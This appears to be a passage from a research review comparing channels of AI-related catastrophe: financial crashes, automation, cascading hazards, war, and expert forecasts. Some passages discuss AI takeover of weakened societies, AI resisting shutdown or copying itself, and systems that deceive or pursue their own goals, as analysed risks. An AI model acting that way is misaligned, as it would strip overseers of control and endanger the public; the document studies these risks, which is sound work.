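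It isn't clear that newer AI makes such crashes more likely. In a 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, listed similar behaviour by AI traders and dependence on a few suppliers among its main concerns. But *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) found that language models followed the crowd less than people had in a laboratory experiment on herd behaviour, although the models herded more when instructed to maximise profit. The experiment also did not include forced sales, in which a fund that owes its lenders cash that day has to sell even if its model recommends against it.

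### A forced seller in July 2026

AI shares went through a version of this loop in the summer of 2026. An index of 30 chipmakers fell 21% in July, its worst month since October 2008, according to Vlastelica's *Wall Street’s favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market* (2026). Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had bet on the AI boom, had to sell billions of dollars of shares to meet margin calls (lenders' demands for more cash or collateral). Kim, a financial writer, cites a television report that the fund's leverage was as high as 4. The fund lost about 67% in July, according to Finnovate's *Situational Awareness Fund* (2026), which cites Reuters.

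Fortune (2026), citing a single unnamed source, reports that the trading firm Jane Street also lost roughly $15 billion in July as the fund's troubles dragged down share prices. Funds that trade by algorithm had already lost about a quarter of their gains for the year by early July. Interactive Brokers, summarising a note from Goldman Sachs, attributes this to chip shares held in many similar portfolios.

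The selling ended when the fund sold its whole share portfolio in one deal, most of it reportedly to the investment firm Citadel. Prices then jumped, which Sosnick (2026), in *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation*, attributes to a forced seller leaving the market. The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, concluded that forced selling amplified July's fall but did not spill over into core markets, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. Borrowing seems to have been the main cause, and none of these accounts attributes the fall to an AI trading program.

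### The size and financing of the AI boom

A general bust in AI investment would be much larger. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from 2025, according to a Financial Times count after their first-quarter results. Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet to around $200 billion. Forecasts for large AI companies' spending in 2028 rose from under $600 billion to over $1 trillion in about half a year, according to *Τράπεζα της Αγγλίας*, a Reporter.gr article in Greek on a July Bank of England report.

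Borrowing pays for a growing part of the AI boom. Realtid's *IMF*, a Swedish article, recalls that in October 2025 the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) said the boom relied mostly on shareholders' money, so a fall in share prices need not spread through the financial system. But the companies that run the largest data centres, known as hyperscalers, now account for 10% of new bonds from financially sound borrowers worldwide, up from less than 1% in 2024, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. Many of those commitments are leases and guarantees for separate companies that build the data centres, so outsiders cannot easily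 tell who would bear a loss.

Some of the financing is also circular. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and its shares rise. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer. In *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, IMF officials Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) describe 14 such deals since 2023. The deals involved about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue.

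### From AI companies to banks, pensions and households

A bust could start if AI earned less money or needed fewer chips than investors expect. Investors already have doubts. On 20 November 2026, the Nasdaq share index fell 5.28% and lost all its gains for the year, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). Prices partly recovered within a week.

Banks would lose money on their loans to AI companies and to the funds that invest in them. Hedge funds' assets, including those bought with borrowed money, grew from $3.9 trillion in 2013 to $12.6 trillion in 2026, according to Peck's *IMF paper warns of hedge fund risks* (2026). The IMF tested how banks would cope with a downturn set off by an AI slowdown and fragile bond markets. Most banks did well, but those with 22% of the world's banking assets ended up with less capital than regulators require, up from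 18% in the previous year's test.

Pension funds and insurers have bought more assets that are hard to sell quickly, and they increasingly use the same asset managers. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that these funds and insurers may therefore all try to sell at once. Households would lose money through their pensions and savings. AI-related companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500, the main American share index, up from a quarter in 2022, so anyone with an ordinary index fund has a large stake in AI. In 2025 the economist and former IMF second-in-command Gita Gopinath estimated that a stock market fall on the scale of the dotcom crash would cost American households over $20 trillion and reduce US growth by about two percentage points through lower consumer spending alone.

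The Bank of England similarly estimates that a sharp fall in AI shares could reduce British output by up to 2.2 percentage points, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026). Almost half the effect would come from turmoil in bond markets and 36% from falling share prices. The recession would be painful, but milder than the one after the 2008 crisis, when British output fell by about 6%.

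The damage from a financial crash depends partly on how the boom was financed. The Nasdaq lost 78% between 2000 and 2002 in the dotcom crash, but the American recession was mild, partly because shareholders bore most of the losses. In 2008 banks and their lenders held the bad debts, and the recession was far deeper. The financing of the AI boom at first looked more like that of the dotcom boom, but it has been moving towards the 2008 pattern.

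Official views have changed accordingly. In April 2026 the IMF thought an AI slowdown would have only a "modest" effect on financial stability. By October, according to MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*, the IMF was warning that the consequences could be global, but that the danger would become systemic only if other weaknesses amplified it. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes the UK financial system as resilient but reports a growing chance that several problems will occur together.

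The IMF wants regulators to limit borrowing in the AI sector and banks' exposure to it. In July the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, ruled out new measures against high AI valuations until the Bank understood the effects better. The Bank also proposed looser limits on bank leverage that month, which is odd timing, though the proposal mainly concerns domestic British lenders.

### Automation, wages and demand

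The investment boom would fail if AI's returns fell short of investors' expectations. If AI succeeds, it could instead damage the economy by replacing workers faster than they find other jobs.

A firm that automates saves on wages, but its workers are other firms' customers. Suppose automation moves $100 billion a year from wages to profits. If workers spend 90 cents of each dollar and shareholders 40 cents, consumer spending falls by $50 billion. Shops and restaurants then earn less and may cut staff too. If the government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%, it also loses $15 billion in revenue just as more people need unemployment benefits. No single firm has a reason to avoid automating, because it keeps all its savings and bears only a tiny part of the lost spending.

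But shareholders may invest their extra profits from automation, which creates jobs elsewhere, and cheaper production can lower prices and leave customers with more to spend. This is roughly what happened when machines replaced most farm workers in rich countries, but it took several generations. The outcome depends mainly on how fast jobs disappear. A country can probably absorb losing 1% of its jobs a year, since people change jobs anyway, but not 10%.

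So far, job losses from AI seem small and concentrated among the young. In a Stanford study updated in August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, compared with 13% in the first version a year earlier. Higher interest rates and a hiring boom after the pandemic may explain part of the gap, so it doesn't show that AI destroyed 19% of these jobs. Even if it had, and the affected group made up 2% of all workers, the loss would be only about 0.4% of total employment.

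The Stanford study itself found no widespread displacement. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers with official records and found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours. The Danish data were collected before companies began using capable agents, so they are weak evidence about the next few years. The youth gap could also be an early sign of wider losses, since firms can stop hiring more easily than they can dismiss people.

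Economists disagree widely about AI's economic effects. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 1% to productivity over a decade. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued in 2023 that growth of 30% a year was about as likely as not this century if AI could replace most human labour. In Korinek and Suh's model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages rise while some tasks still need people, because those tasks become the bottleneck. Once machines can do every task, output grows quickly but wages collapse.

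If Acemoglu is right, mass displacement is unlikely, but much of the $725 billion was probably a bad investment. If Korinek and Suh's full automation arrives, investors may do well while workers lose their income. Workers and investors could still both be hurt if cheap AI models that anyone can run replace many workers and ruin the companies that borrowed to build expensive data centres.

### What depressions do to mortality

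Whether an economic crash counts as a catastrophe depends heavily on the definition. The 272 experts surveyed in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave a more than 10% chance that inequality and unemployment from AI would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, even with some practical safeguards. But the survey's examples of catastrophe include $100 billion in damage, which is a low threshold for a financial crisis. The July fall in chip shares erased $2.2 trillion of market value, although lost market value isn't the same as damage. Grey and Segerie count the people affected as well as deaths, and they include mass unemployment that destabilises entire economies. By their definition, an economic crash could be a catastrophe without killing many people.

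Even very deep depressions cause far fewer than the 800 million deaths that would count as a global catastrophe. The US economy shrank by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933. Suicides rose, but *Life and Death During the Great Depression* (Tapia Granados and Diez Roux, 2009) found that overall mortality fell and life expectancy increased by several years. One likely reason is that people drove less and had fewer accidents at work.

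Poorer countries have less protection. The economists Friedman and Schady estimated that the 2008 financial crisis led to between 28,000 and 50,000 extra infant deaths in sub-Saharan Africa in 2009. The worst modern example is probably Russia after the Soviet collapse, where a 2003 BMJ study estimated 2.5 to 3 million premature adult deaths over ten years. Heavy drinking and a failing state contributed to the deaths, as well as poverty. The upper estimate is about 2% of Russia's population, and the same rate worldwide would mean 160 million deaths, a fifth of the threshold.

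A financial crash causes relatively few direct deaths because it changes who owns what and who can pay, but leaves farms, power stations and hospitals in place. There is normally still enough food, which might not be true after a nuclear war, although a government has to get it to people who can't afford it.

### Financial crises and political extremism

An economic crash could also do harm through politics. In *Going to Extremes* (2016), Funke, Schularick and Trebesch studied more than 800 elections in 20 developed countries since 1870. After a financial crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30% on average, which would take a party from 10% to 13%. Ordinary recessions had no comparable effect, perhaps because voters blame a financial crisis on bankers and politicians. Most of the political effects faded within a decade.

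Averages hide extreme cases such as Germany, where the Nazi vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932. Doerr, Gissler and colleagues (2022) found in *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* that the Nazis gained more in towns whose firms had depended on a large bank that failed in 1931. The crisis was one of several causes of the Nazis' rise, along with defeat in the First World War and a weak constitution, but the war Hitler started killed far more people than the Depression did. Researchers have much less evidence about mass unemployment from automation, which might last longer than a financial crisis and leave voters with no reason to expect their old jobs back.

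### What central banks can and cannot stop

Central banks can usually interrupt a crash because they can create money and buy when others are forced to sell. In September 2022, falling government bond prices forced British pension funds to sell their bonds, which lowered prices further. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds over the next few weeks, and the spiral stopped. In the early 1930s, the US Federal Reserve let thousands of banks fail, and many economists think this made the Depression much worse.

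High inflation makes a rescue harder, because new money can push prices up further. The IMF expects global inflation of 4.7% in 2026, according to The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026). Of 33 large central banks, 14 have raised interest rates since the second quarter. These banks would probably cut them in an AI crash, but perhaps later than they should.

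Government debt is a bigger worry. In 2008 investors bought government bonds for safety, which let governments borrow cheaply to save banks. If investors were selling government bonds along with other assets, a government might be unable to afford a rescue, and the central bank would have to finance it at the risk of yet more inflation. Bond yields, which rise when prices fall, are already near their highest in almost two decades in several rich countries. Vamvakidis and Wu think policymakers have much less room to respond to shocks than they used to. A country that has borrowed in dollars is in a worse position, because its central bank can't create them. In past crises the Federal Reserve lent dollars to selected foreign central banks, but it might not do so for a rival or during a war.

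Money also can't restore a payment system that a cyberattack has disabled, or make people employable again. If AI permanently replaced a large part of the workforce, a government could still support demand by taxing profits and giving the money to its citizens. The United States and China could probably do this, since they have the leading AI companies. A country such as the Philippines, where more than a million people work in call centres and similar services, might lose the wages while the profits went to companies abroad that it couldn't tax.

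## How one kind of harm sets off another

A financial crash does not damage farms or power stations, but a government busy rescuing its banks may handle an epidemic or a border dispute badly. Anyone who studies each kind of harm separately will miss effects like this.

### Triggering, amplifying and compounding

The UNDRR and International Science Council describe three relationships between hazards in their 2025 revision of the hazard list. One is triggering, in which one hazard causes another. For example, a tropical storm can flood the sewers, and the flooding can lead to cholera. Similarly, an AI agent might hack into a power company and cause a blackout, which stops the pumps that supply a city's water.

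One hazard amplifies a later one by making it more likely or larger. A drought, for example, makes wildfires more likely. AI-generated rumours about vaccines could make the next epidemic larger, though they wouldn't start it.

Hazards compound when they affect the same place or period and their combined damage differs from the sum of the damage each would do alone. They may be unrelated, like an earthquake during extreme cold. If AI shares collapsed in the same month that a new disease appeared, a government would have to pay for extra hospital care just as its tax revenue fell.

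The diagrams in the revised hazard profiles show only triggering. The profiles mention amplifying effects in the text where information is available and mostly leave out compounding, which the two organisations admit is a big simplification. This approach is a sensible start for floods and landslides but suits AI less well, because much of the harm from AI may come from making other hazards worse. Amplification is also harder to prove than triggering, since investigators can't say which infections a rumour caused in the way they can trace a blackout to a break-in.

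### From a payments attack to a military crisis

Suppose an unknown attacker uses AI agents to disable a country's main payment system for several days. Bank customers rush to withdraw their money, the government blames a rival state, and both countries put their forces on alert. There is some evidence for each step, but no known cyberattack has set off the whole sequence.

Attackers have disrupted large payments before. In November 2023, ransomware hit the American arm of ICBC, China's largest bank. The American arm temporarily owed another bank $9 billion and had to send some settlement details by messenger on a USB stick. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that disabling any one of the five most active US banks would disrupt 38% of the payment network on average. Banks can limit the damage by extending deadlines and settling the most urgent payments by hand, or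 by switching to a backup that doesn't share the same software.

The evidence that a cyberattack can cause a bank run is weaker. In 2024 the IMF found modest deposit outflows from smaller American banks after cyberattacks, but nothing like the run on Silicon Valley Bank. A payments failure makes it hard to move money out, so a run might begin only once the system is working again. Deposit insurance and emergency loans from the central bank usually stop a run. In March 2023 the US government guaranteed even the uninsured deposits at Silicon Valley Bank, but such a guarantee might reassure customers less if they couldn't see their balances.

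Attackers can also mislead investigators about who they are. The hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea planted clues in their code that pointed to North Korea. More than two years later, the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Sharing technical evidence with neutral experts would help prevent a false accusation. But this takes time, and a government facing panicked depositors has a reason to name a culprit quickly.

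The link from a cyberattack to military force looks weakest. Western governments responded to the NotPetya worm, probably the costliest cyberattack so far, with sanctions and criminal charges. After an attack disabled government services in Albania in 2022, the country considered asking its NATO allies for collective defence, but only cut diplomatic ties with Iran. In survey experiments by the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, Americans were less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. But none of these cases involved two nuclear powers already close to war.

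When two harms happen together, it can also be easy to mistake which one caused the other. In June 2025, during a war between Israel and Iran, hackers disrupted one of Iran's largest banks. The war came before the attack, but an observer who knew only that the two happened together could think the attack caused the war.

Any story this detailed is improbable, because every step in it has to happen. But a cyberattack could lead to a crisis in many other ways, and a safeguard that works against one may do nothing about the rest.

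### What a crash could add to the risk of war

AI is an indirect risk factor for war if it makes war more likely through something else, such as a financial crisis. Even a small increase in the chance of war can matter more than the deaths the crisis causes directly.

Suppose that without a financial crisis, a war between great powers has a 1% chance of starting each year, or about 9.6% over a decade. If a crisis doubles the yearly chance for five of those years, the chance over the decade rises to about 14%, an increase of 4.5 percentage points. If the crisis has a 20% chance of happening in that decade, the possibility of it adds a fifth of this increase, or about 0.9 points, to the risk of war.

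If one such war in ten became a nuclear war that killed two billion people, the extra 0.9 points would mean about 1.8 million expected deaths. A 20% chance of a crisis that directly killed 50,000 people, the upper estimate for infant deaths in sub-Saharan Africa after 2008, would mean 10,000 expected deaths. Even if the crisis raised the yearly chance of war from 1% to just 1.1%, the expected indirect deaths would be about 18 times the direct ones.

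Nobody knows how much a financial crisis would raise the risk of war. The Second World War followed the Depression, but no war between great powers followed the 2008 crisis, and two cases are too few to estimate the effect. The calculation also doesn't show that preventing financial crises is the best way to prevent war, since in this example more than 90% of the risk would remain without them.

### How AI could weaken the response to other disasters

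A polycrisis is a group of crises that do more damage together than they would separately. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes four ways harms from AI could leave a society less able to cope with other problems. Unemployment and inequality could lead to unrest and attempted coups. Frequent AI disasters could use up the staff and money that other emergencies need, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Rich people with private hospitals and gated communities might notice little of this and have less reason to help fix it. Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what the problem is.

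A society in this state would be more vulnerable to a pandemic or a nuclear war, even one that had nothing to do with AI. Bales argues that it would also be more vulnerable to an AI takeover. AI systems would need less skill to seize control if powerful groups had already handed them many decisions, and divided institutions would be slower to recognise the danger and act. So unemployment or disinformation could make loss of control more likely without making any AI system more capable or hostile.

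Bales claims only that such a polycrisis is plausible enough to study. He deliberately focuses on interactions that make things worse, though he notes that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation and that AI could make governments more capable. We therefore can't conclude from his argument whether AI will weaken societies overall, but it gives us good reason to doubt any estimate that treats the kinds of harm as independent.

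### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. A decisive risk comes from one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system pursuing a goal that is disastrous for people. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that wear down a society's resilience until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse.

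In the decisive case, a single AI system reaches almost every part of society, and nothing counteracts its growing power. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems each harm one part of society, and the harms then reinforce each other. Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative case to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the combined effect may be irreversible.

In her illustration, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, false content has ruined public debate, and surveillance has spread to democracies. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse, riots break out, and disinformation makes it harder to restore order. With every government busy at home, regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

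The scenario shows clearly how the channels could connect, but it's a poor test of the accumulative idea. An attack that cuts off power to billions of people would be a catastrophe in almost any society, so the reader can't tell how much the earlier erosion contributed. A better illustration would start with a shock that today's societies survive fairly easily, such as a blackout in one country, and explain why societies weakened by that erosion could not survive it.

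### Whether repair keeps up with damage

Societies also adapt and recover. Past civilisations have collapsed without causing human extinction or a permanent worldwide collapse. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread fast but much weaker evidence that recovery would fail, since world output fell by about 3% in 2020 and was back above its earlier level the next year.

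Much of the disagreement is about whether damage builds up faster than people can repair it. Suppose that AI disruptions reduce a society's resilience by 5 points a year, and that each year it repairs 20% of its accumulated losses. The losses will level off at 25 points. If it repairs only 10% a year, they will level off at 50. If a society collapses once it has lost more than 80 points, a sudden shock of 40 would make the slower-repairing society collapse, because its losses would reach 90. The faster-repairing one would survive with losses of 65.

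The yearly disruptions are the same in both cases, so a count of AI incidents couldn't distinguish them. In the model, the rate of repair is constant. But if disasters exhaust the people who do the repairs, as Bales fears, the rate falls as losses grow, and the losses may never level off.

In 2007 and 2008, rising food and fuel prices led India, Vietnam and other countries to restrict rice exports, and the world price of rice roughly tripled within months. The economists Will Martin and Kym Anderson later estimated that governments' attempts to protect their own consumers caused about 45% of the increase in rice prices between 2006 and 2008. Each government was responding sensibly to its own shortage, but together they made the crisis worse. Prices fell after Japan said it might sell rice from its reserves, so a fairly small intervention may have helped stop the panic.

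Europe adapted well to a larger shock. Russia supplied about 45% of the European Union's gas imports in 2021 and about 15% in 2023. Industry and households paid much higher prices for a time, but governments found other suppliers, people used less gas, and the widespread winter blackouts many had feared did not happen.

Around 1200 BC, several connected states in the eastern Mediterranean collapsed within a few decades. Greece lost writing for about four centuries. Egypt survived, though weakened, and the region eventually recovered. Recovery might be harder after a worldwide collapse today, because people have already used much of the coal and oil that is easy to reach. But survivors would have books, scrap metal and much knowledge that earlier societies lacked.

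There is currently more evidence that crises can worsen each other than that they can combine to cause permanent harm. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need models of these feedbacks and reliable signs that a society is close to its limit. Without such signs, people may recognise an accumulative catastrophe only after the final shock.

### One model in several sectors

Harms can also occur together because they share a cause. If a bank, an army and a power company all use the same AI model, one flaw in the model could disrupt all three, even if no disruption causes another.

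If three sectors share a flaw, they are far more likely to fail together than if their failures were independent. Separating their networks wouldn't help, because each sector already has the flaw.

A software failure that hits several sectors at once would be especially hard to handle because sectors normally help each other. Soldiers deliver generators during a blackout, and banks lend to a utility that has to replace its equipment. Officials who see payments, electricity and military communications fail in the same hour may also reasonably suspect an attack by a hostile state, and the software supplier might need days to find the real cause.

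### When reducing one risk raises another

The UNDRR and International Science Council note that one hazard can make another less likely. Measures against COVID-19, for instance, nearly eliminated seasonal flu in many countries in the winter of 2020–21. But a measure that reduces one danger from AI can increase another.

Restricting access to powerful models makes it harder for terrorists to use them, but leaves their benefits and power with a few companies and governments. Bales considers extreme concentration of power a possible existential catastrophe in its own right. Publishing the models would spread that power, but would also make misuse harder to prevent. Surveillance presents a similar choice, since the same system can find people planning an attack or a protest.

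For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of separate bodies that monitor different sectors. She thinks governments can combine the two. They probably can, but an authority strong enough to stop a dangerous project anywhere would also be very useful to a would-be dictator.

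Faster defences also carry risks. An automated system that blocks a cyberattack within seconds may save a power grid, but if it also retaliates, it may hit the wrong country before anyone has checked who was responsible.

Using several AI suppliers reduces the risk that one flaw stops everything, but gives thieves more targets. If each supplier independently has a 2% chance per year of having a dangerous model stolen, the yearly chance of at least one theft is about 6% with three suppliers and about 18% with ten. Three suppliers may be a reasonable compromise, as long as their models don't share the same flaws.

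## Comparing the catastrophic potential of the channels

Which channel looks worst depends on what one compares. The table below gives rough judgements based on the evidence for each channel. "Worst plausible harm" means the largest harm for which someone has described a full path, even if some steps have little evidence.

| Channel | Worst plausible harm | Speed | Self-propagation | Reversibility | Warning time | Strength of evidence |
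|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | Over 800 million deaths; the Black Death probably killed a larger share of humanity | Weeks to months, as people infect each other | Strong: each case can cause more than one other | Societies have recovered from past plagues | None before a secret release, then perhaps weeks | Strong for contagion, mixed for AI's help to novices |
| Cyberattacks | Up to $1 trillion in losses, but far fewer deaths than a pandemic | Hours for a worm to spread; weeks of outage before many people die | Strong for worms, none for attacks on chosen targets | Usually good, unless attackers break machinery that is slow to replace | Little, as intruders can hide for years | Strong for break-ins, weak for mass deaths |
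| Accidents and loss of control | Human extinction, if AI systems defeat every attempt to stop them | Minutes for a faulty update, perhaps decades for a gradual handover | Possible if AI systems copy themselves; Anthropic found no such case | Good in known incidents, none after a permanent loss of control | Possibly weeks, but OpenAI took 68 days to notice | Strong for accidents, weak for AI that resists shutdown |
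| War | About five billion deaths, mostly from famine | Half an hour for a missile, then years of poor harvests | Strong: each side responds to the other and allies join in | Poor: no country has had to recover from a large nuclear war | Days or weeks in a crisis, minutes after a launch | Strong for nuclear weapons, weak for AI's influence |
| Surveillance | A permanent worldwide dictatorship, though this is unlikely | Years | Weak: governments buy and copy each other's tools | Uncertain: most dictatorships end, but AI may prolong them | Years, though fear may stop people from acting | Strong for use in repression, weak for permanence |
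| Economic crash | Over $20 trillion in losses, with millions of indirect deaths | Minutes for a trading crash, years for falling wages | Strong: forced sales lower prices and force more sales | Usually good for prices, worse for lost jobs | Months of general warnings, but no date | Strong for crashes, weak for AI as the cause |

Adding up scores across the columns would be misleading, because speed matters mainly when the harm is also large and hard to undo. The Flash Crash of 2010 was fast, self-reinforcing and came with almost no warning, so it would score badly in three columns, yet most prices recovered within half an hour. War is the clearest case of harm that is fast, large and hard to undo. A permanent dictatorship would build up slowly enough for people to notice, but they might be unable to undo it.

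The last column also shows that, in every row, the evidence is weakest for the part that would make AI responsible for a catastrophe. Researchers have tried to fill this gap by asking experts.

### The survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest attempt so far to compare AI risks with each other. A team led from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks for the five years to late 2030. The team used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's figures and reasons, and can then change their answers. 214 experts finished all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

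For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Experts did this once for a future in which governments and companies carry on as before, and again for one in which they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if nothing changes. They gave the highest chance, 21.5%, to "dangerous capabilities", meaning AI systems that can deceive, hack or help make weapons. They gave 21% to the deliberate use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks, 18% to the concentration of power, and about 17% to competition between AI developers or states.

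With practical mitigation, five risks stayed above 10%:

- dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm (12% each)
- inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power (11% each)

None of the 24 risks fell below 5%. Competition dropped furthest, to 7%, along with dangerous capabilities. AI systems that pursue their own goals fell from about 17% to 9%. Saeri and colleagues can't tell whether the experts think these risks are easier to reduce or whether high figures have further to fall. They deliberately left "practical" vague, so each expert may have imagined different policies. The figure for environmental harm comes from only 34 people, the smallest group for any risk.

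These percentages can't be added up, and the researchers did not ask for a combined figure. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. But the risks overlap a great deal. For example, a biological weapon made with AI would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The true combined figure could therefore be much closer to the highest single one.

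The averages also hide disagreement, which was greatest about catastrophic outcomes. If eight experts say 5% and two say 85%, the mean is 21%, although most of the group thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely. People who agree to answer a survey on AI risk are also probably more worried than their peers. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their experts have no track record as forecasters.

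### How the threshold changes the order

The survey sets a low bar for "catastrophic". An outcome qualifies if it causes more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in damage, or comparable harm that is harder to count, such as a total surveillance state. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions". This is misleading because that figure includes outcomes in which companies lose a lot of money but nobody dies.

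Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some risks already do more damage than that each year. Even the new threshold is below the estimated $500 billion annual cost of ordinary cybercrime. They also admit that the different kinds of harm may not be equally severe. A permanent authoritarian regime, for instance, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

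The threshold for a global catastrophe is 800 million deaths, 800 times the survey's threshold. COVID-19 easily exceeds the survey's threshold but reaches at most 2.5% of the higher one. The 2008 financial crisis exceeds the survey's threshold through financial losses alone, since the IMF estimated in 2009 that banks and other investors would lose about $4 trillion, but its death toll is far below 800 million.

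An economic crash may be the most likely catastrophe under the survey's definition, but one of the least likely if a catastrophe must kill 800 million people. Cyberattacks also rank lower under the second definition, since a very bad worm could cost $100 billion but would be unlikely to kill millions. Pathogens and nuclear war remain near the top under both definitions, as does loss of control if one accepts the later steps in the argument for it. Surveillance counts as a catastrophe only if the definition includes lost freedom.

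The larger event's relative likelihood depends on how heavy-tailed the harm is. If deaths follow a power law with an exponent of 0.5, roughly the value for wars, an event 800 times larger is about 28 times less likely. With an exponent of 1.5, it is more than 22,000 times less likely. A 20% chance of a million deaths could therefore mean a 0.7% chance of 800 million deaths or practically no chance, depending on the exponent.

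The survey also can't be used to rank the six channels, because its categories don match them. MIT's definitions of the 24 risks include no separate item for war or for a financial crash, so the absence of war from the results doesn't show that the experts thought it unlikely. Autonomous and nuclear weapons come under the same heading as malware and engineered pathogens, so the 21% for that heading could be almost entirely about cyberattacks. A crash could fall under inequality and unemployment or under "multi-agent risks", which include cascading failures. Surveillance shares an item with disinformation.

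### AI beside asteroids and volcanoes

A 2022 US law required the government to assess catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. The *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, published in 2024 by the American research organisation RAND, compares AI with asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. For each hazard, it estimates the likelihood and consequences where possible, and assesses whether the risk will change within a decade. RAND expected the risks that people drive, including AI, to grow and the natural ones to stay about the same.

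The comparison is useful but uneven. Geologists can use craters to estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth, and astronomers can track the large ones, but AI has no similar record. The six hazards also overlap. RAND counts pandemics from synthetic biology under pandemics, though AI could help cause one, and a nuclear war that AI contributed to would belong in two chapters. Ranking AI against nuclear war therefore requires first deciding where to count the cases that involve both.

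*Four new horsemen of an apocalypse*, a review of research on solar flares, supervolcanoes, pandemics and AI, concludes that AI probably poses the highest risk of the four. It covers only disasters much larger than the 2008 crisis or COVID-19. The review also finds AI the hardest of the four to predict, so it is hard to be confident that AI ranks first. It notes that AI might reduce some of the other risks, for example by helping to prevent an engineered pandemic.

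### Forecasts and the spread between groups

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the newest large survey of forecasts, reports what AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public expected in May and June 2026. For the largest harms, the institute asked about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The median expert gave the following chances.

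| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 10% assumes rapid progress, so it is not a forecast of what will happen. Someone who thought rapid and slow progress equally likely, and ruled out anything in between, would put the chance by 2100 at 6%. The median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. Some forecasters who gave AI a high share argued that it will soon play a part in almost any disaster, which is RAND's overlap problem again.

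The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts about two of the channels separately. The median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that at least two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. The experts expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress or $70 billion with rapid progress, which is a large increase but hardly enough to end civilisation.

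Groups of forecasters disagree more as the harm gets larger. The next table adds two older results to the 2026 survey. One is from the 2022 forecasting tournament, which Hadshar describes in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute. The other is from the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which covers a project with 22 people who disagreed about the danger.

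| Harm caused by AI | Lower group | Higher group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050 | Public, 35% | Superforecasters, 70% | 2 |
| Death of over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | Superforecasters, 2.13% | AI experts, 12% | 6 |
| Existential catastrophe, by 2100 | Sceptics, 0.12% | Concerned experts, 20% | 170 |

The last ratio is partly a product of the design, since the organisers chose people who disagreed. Even so, superforecasters are much less worried than experts about the death of 10% of humanity, but slightly more confident (70% to 62%) that AI will cause a smaller disaster. So the disagreement is less about whether AI will do serious harm than about whether anything will stop that harm from growing. In the 2026 survey, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into action in time.

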